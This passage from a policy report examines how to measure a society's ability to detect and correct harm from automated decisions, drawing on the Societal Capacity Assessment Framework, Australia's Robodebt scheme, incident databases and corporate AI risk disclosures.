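It is hard to say who is responsible for the missing tests. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, businesses build their own agents from templates, some of which run in the background without approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents. Its customers cannot inspect the OpenAI models the agents run on, but they could test a finished agent on their own records. They would then need HubSpot to warn them whenever the model changed, because the earlier results might no longer apply.

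## How society's readiness is assessed

A bank may use an agent that nobody has tested properly, and even an agent that has passed every test will make some wrong decisions. How much harm these cause depends partly on how prepared the people and institutions around the software are. Suppose two countries buy the same welfare program, which wrongly refuses 1% of claims. One country notices within a week, repays everyone and fixes the fault. In the other, claimants spend years trying to get an official to listen, so the same fault does more harm.

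Societal preparedness is a society's ability to prevent, detect, absorb and correct harm from automated decisions. Many national indices instead measure readiness to adopt AI. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index, for example, scores countries on digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation and regulation, but only regulation has much to do with correcting a wrong decision. Good infrastructure could even increase the harm, because a government with fast networks and well-organised data can automate more decisions at once.

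Bengio and colleagues call a similar capacity "resilience" and divide it into resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to shocks. They do not list detection separately, but it deserves its own entry where machines make decisions, because a wrongly refused claim, unlike a power cut, may be visible only to the claimant, who may assume the refusal was correct.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

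*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from disaster research to assess how ready a country is for the risks of advanced AI. An assessor first defines the framework's three capacities, which can't be observed directly, and then chooses measurable indicators for each.

| Capacity | Meaning | Example for cyberattacks | Example for chemical and biological attacks |
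|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society easier to harm | Share of people who bank online | Hospital beds per person |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | How widely organisations install security updates | Stockpiles of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the longer term | Training of future security specialists | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

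To choose an indicator, the assessor needs a theory of how the harm would happen and what would limit it. The data can come from officials' answers to a questionnaire, outside experts or existing statistics. Some indicators are only rough proxies. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from its number of developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although most of those developers do other work. They describe their selection as indicative and want later versions to justify each choice.

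The capacities also overlap, because a shortage of hospital beds makes a country both easier to harm and slower to recover. The researchers considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond at all. This would have separated vulnerability cleanly from coping capacity, but they decided that harm would be too hard to measure.

Adding up the indicators into one score would also be a problem, because strength in one area may not make up for weakness in another. Bengio and colleagues give an example from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

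### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data and did not attempt an overall score. The results were hard to interpret, as these pairs of figures show.

| Subject | Encouraging result | Discouraging result |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare capacity | 5th in the world | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in OECD countries |
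| Cybersecurity | Top tier of a United Nations agency's index | Only 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |
| Control of dangerous biological research | 2nd in the world | A score of 50%, with no duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

The two world rankings come from the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics. A country's rank doesn't show whether it is ready, because it can come second with half the possible marks if almost every country is badly prepared.

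The researchers said they lacked a baseline. They had not defined how prepared a country should be or collected figures from other countries to compare with Australia's, so they could only suggest areas for improvement, such as medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. Those suggestions are sensible, but officials could probably have reached them without the framework.

Gandhi and colleagues considered including risks from autonomous systems and loss of control but left them out because the definitions were too undeveloped. Their indicators therefore provide little information about automated decisions. An assessor could still use the three capacities but measure them with different indicators.

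### Indicators for automated decisions

For automated decisions, vulnerability would include how many decisions depend on one system and how long the people affected could manage without the money, licence or treatment it controls. Adaptive capacity would include laws, independent auditors and the habit of changing rules that have produced wrong decisions. Most of the new indicators would measure coping capacity.

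| Indicator | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Wrong decisions made before someone with the power to stop the system learns of the fault | A government that never looks will record no faults |
| Stopping | Time between learning of the fault and halting the system | Officials may deny that they knew |
| Appeal | Share of wrongly treated people who get their decision corrected | Few appeals may mean few errors or a hopeless procedure |
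| Reversal | Time until the authority corrects every wrong decision, including those nobody appealed | An authority may close a case long before it repays the money |
| Compensation | Share of their losses that people recover, and how long it takes | Money cannot make up for some losses |

Delay matters as much as the error rate. If a system makes v decisions a month and a share e of them are wrong, and officials take d months to detect the fault and s months to stop the system, the number of wrong decisions is

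N = v × e × (d + s)

Suppose a ministry's software decides 50,000 claims a month and gets 2% wrong. If officials detect the fault after three months and stop the software a month later, it will have made 4,000 wrong decisions. A version that errs half as often will make just as many wrong decisions if officials take eight months to stop it instead of four. If each of the 4,000 people affected then waits six months for a correction, they will spend a total of 24,000 months without money they are owed.

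These indicators can also be used to set a baseline that does not depend on other countries. If most claimants have enough savings for four weeks, the ministry needs to restore a wrongly stopped payment within that time. A ministry that takes six months is unprepared even if ministries in every other country take a year.

### How the Robodebt calculation went wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test of these indicators because the country already had tribunals, courts, a free press and an ombudsman who investigates complaints against the government. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a review by the then acting ombudsman, describes the scheme's origins. The welfare department had compared claimants' reported earnings with tax records since 2004. It found about 300,000 mismatches a year, but staff had time to investigate only the 20,000 or so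 that looked most suspicious.

Under the new scheme, the department stopped asking employers for missing pay records and left claimants to find them. If a claimant did not reply or left gaps, the software filled in the missing pay with average income from tax records. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17.

The average was the wrong figure because a claimant's entitlement depends on income in each fortnight. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A claimant who earned nothing during 13 fortnights on benefits is entitled to the full A$500 for each. If averaging credits that person with A$1,000 a fortnight from a job earlier in the year, the benefit falls to

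500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The software would therefore send a bill for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, to someone who owed nothing. The department sometimes added a 10% recovery fee.

Averaging could also hide a real debt. A claimant who earned nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next, but reported no income, would owe A$50 under the same rules. The average of A$100 a fortnight would not reduce the benefit, so the software would calculate no debt. Glenn reported that averaging helped some claimants and overstated the debts of others.

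These errors were predictable. An analysis of official data for the later royal commission, summarised by its author on Austaxpolicy, found that few claimants with earnings had a stable income over a financial year. The share was below 3% for people on youth payments and between 5% and 10% for those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. If officials had checked even 20 averaged debts against payslips, they would probably have found most of the amounts wrong.

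### Who noticed, and how long correction took

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services were the first to notice that averaging did not fit the law, and they advised so in late 2014, before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that an official intentionally misled the department in 2015, while the department was helping to prepare the proposal for ministers. The dates below come mainly from *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, and from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

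| Date | Event | Time since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Staff start using the new method by hand | – |
| September 2016 | Full automation begins | 14 months |
| End of 2016 | Heavy public criticism | 17 months |
| November 2019 | Government stops basing debts solely on averaged income | 4 years 4 months |
| 2020 | Government cancels all debts that relied on averaging | About 5 years |
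| 2022 | Claimants receive a first A$112 million | About 7 years |
| June 2026 | Federal Court approves a further A$475 million | 11 years |
| Mid-2028 | First individually assessed payments expected | 13 years |

Claimants and their advocates noticed problems soon after the scheme was automated. The ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about it between November 2016 and January 2017. Glenn's review criticised the confusing letters, poor help for claimants and rushed introduction, but accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", the department that ran the scheme.

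That standard could not reveal the main fault. A debt can follow correctly from the figures a department holds and still be false, because the department does not hold the payslips. The ombudsman's office was also working with bad information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official intentionally misled it during the 2017 review. (The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.)

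Appeals worked for some individuals without changing the scheme. In 2017 tribunal members began rejecting debts based on averaging. The department accepted these decisions without appealing and kept using the method on everyone else. An appeal would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An assessor who counted successful appeals would have missed the method's continued use, and would have learned more by asking whether a successful appeal led anyone to check similar cases.

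A second review, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, appeared in April 2019, but the scheme continued for another seven months. A test case brought by Deanna Amato, who had worked full time for six months and then become a student, stopped it. The government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) shows how much the delay mattered. The royal commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. About 220,000 reviews had been carried out by then, and about 929,000 more, or 81% of the total, were started afterwards. Not every review led to a debt or relied on averaging, so these are not counts of wrong decisions. At the planned pace, each month of delay added about 65,000 reviews, more than the manual process completed in three years,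 so complaints procedures that had been fast enough before were now far too slow.

The Robodebt scheme was supposed to recover A$1.7 billion. According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, redress will come to about A$2.4 billion. This includes A$1.76 billion in cancelled debts, of which the government had collected only about A$751 million. The two rounds of compensation and the new settlement's legal and administrative costs come to about A$660 million.

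Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reported that about 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 people affected had registered for the new payments, which will average about A$3,800. The government had raised debts automatically but made people apply for compensation, though some of those who didn't register may not have been eligible. The case also involved two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

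On these indicators, Australia noticed the fault but did badly at stopping the system. The royal commission wrote of the "ineffectiveness of what one might consider institutional checks and balances". An assessor who only counted institutions in 2015 would probably have rated the country highly.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended measures that could serve as indicators of adaptive capacity. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain their automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules behind them, and a public body should be able to audit the systems. It also recommended that departments identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and that officials have a legal duty to help the ombudsman. In November 2023, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle,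 and promised a legal framework for automated decisions. An assessor can check whether each measure exists, but would learn more by testing it, for example by sending the auditor a known error and timing the response.

### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public example, relies largely on news coverage. It lists the whole Robodebt scheme as a single incident with 39 reports attached, including The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). The scheme therefore counts the same in the incident total as a minor incident affecting one person.

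The totals also depend on what journalists hear about and find interesting. A crash involving a famous company is likely to appear, while a wrongly refused benefit in a country with few reporters probably won't. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. More harm, more use of AI and more press attention could each explain the rise.

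Incident counts also leave out the total number of decisions, so Pan and colleagues declined to calculate failure rates from them. Suppose one country records 50 incidents in a billion automated decisions, and another records 10 in 10 million. The second country has fewer incidents but 20 times the rate. Even a correct rate would be an incomplete measure of preparedness, because it leaves out how quickly anyone remedied the harm.

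Governments could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report incidents, as the EU does for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Few such reporting channels exist for anyone else. Gandhi and colleagues found no documented case of the Australian government using AI incident databases, which suggests that it had no systematic view of such failures even after Robodebt.

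### What large companies disclose

Outsiders can seldom inspect how companies manage the many automated systems they run. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) therefore examined what companies say in public. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, searching 539 annual reports and other documents for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in their earlier Delphi study. A language model classified the passages, and people checked the results.

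Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimated the share at 62%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. Companies mentioned discrimination most often and seldom mentioned the risks closest to autonomous decisions.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| System failure | 18% |
| Overreliance | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
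| Misalignment | 2% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% |

A food manufacturer may have little reason to write about misalignment, so some of these omissions are reasonable. To account for this, the researchers compared each company's statements with the Delphi experts' ratings of its sector. Companies in more vulnerable sectors did acknowledge more risks, but even when experts rated a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies didn't mention it 77% of the time. The experts had also found that the people most exposed to AI risks are mostly not those responsible for reducing them, and companies with more responsibility for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it.

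Silence is weak evidence that a company is unprepared, because the company may manage a risk well but keep quiet for fear of criticism. A company may also acknowledge a risk without acting on it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one precaution, but they rarely specified which risk it addressed. The study also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange. It excluded all government departments too, so it would have missed Robodebt.

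Disclosure may still be worth requiring, because it can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions, and that cut them by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. AI risks are harder to measure than emissions, so a similar rule for AI might lead to longer reports but not safer systems.

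### Exercises, legal reviews and surveys

In an emergency exercise, officials and companies act out their response to an imagined disaster. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran the federal government's first such exercise with industry on an AI security incident, involving more than 50 experts. An exercise can reveal problems that a questionnaire would probably miss, such as two agencies each expecting the other to switch off a system.

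Exercises suit sudden events better than slow ones. No single day of Robodebt would have led officials to call an emergency meeting, and the people in charge were defending the system. A ministry could adapt the method by planting 100 false debts in a copy of its records and timing how long staff take to find them, halt the process and arrange refunds.

A good exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. In 2016 the British government simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Many of the exercise's recommendations had still not been fully carried out when COVID-19 arrived.

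Legal reviews establish whether people have rights and whether officials have kept to the law. They are the most thorough of these methods because reviewers can demand documents and question witnesses, but they are slow. The royal commission had a budget of about A$30 million and reported more than three years after the government stopped averaging. A review of the rules alone would be quicker and could find gaps such as the lack of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but it could not establish whether the overseers required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act have enough time to do the job.

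Surveys measure what people know, use and expect. The consultancy KPMG found in 2025 that 50% of Australians used AI at least semi-regularly, compared with an average of 66% across 47 countries. These figures measure adoption, but a more relevant survey would measure how many people knew a machine had decided their case and how many had managed to get a mistake corrected.

Business leaders' confidence is a closer measure of preparedness, but it may be misplaced. In a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people from 57 countries, published in 2025, 15% of respondents in Europe and North America doubted that their country could respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 42% in Latin America. The difference could reflect real preparations or greater trust in government, and trusting their welfare department in 2016 did not better protect Australians from its mistakes.

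### Whether any method predicts how well a society copes

The methods all indicate that formal arrangements are a poor guide to practice. Australia was ranked in the top tier for cybersecurity while most of its government bodies failed to meet the required practices. Large companies describe precautions without linking them to risks. Robodebt continued despite two ombudsman's reviews and many tribunal rulings against it.

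Assessments conflict most clearly when they use different standards. Glenn judged the Robodebt debts accurate by the department's own data in the same year that tribunal members found them unsupported by evidence of what people had earned. Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because a country can have many recorded incidents either because its systems are bad or because its press and regulators are good at finding faults. Treating a high count as a sign of poor preparedness would penalise countries that look for faults most thoroughly.

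Nobody has shown that any of these methods predicts how well a society copes with harm from automated decisions. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence even that the usual protective measures work against AI risks. The nearest test comes from epidemics. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues later used for Australia, ranked the United States first, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th. In the pandemic that followed, New Zealand had far fewer deaths per person than the other two.

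That comparison is a little unfair to the index, since New Zealand is a remote island and poorer countries recorded fewer of their deaths. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for age and unrecorded deaths and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. The United States still did much worse than its rank suggested. Such an index may therefore be useful for comparing groups of countries but badly wrong about a single country, possibly because it measures what a government can do and not whether its leaders will do it. Robodebt involved a similar gap between ability and willingness, since ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time.

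A similar test for automated decisions would need readiness scores from before a failure and reliable dates for what happened afterwards. Governments could start by publishing, for every serious fault, when somebody first reported it, when officials stopped the system and when the last person got their money back. Large failures are rare, so a comparison between countries might take a decade, but welfare offices, tax authorities and banks make small errors every week. Researchers could use their records to learn much sooner whether organisations that score well also correct their mistakes faster.
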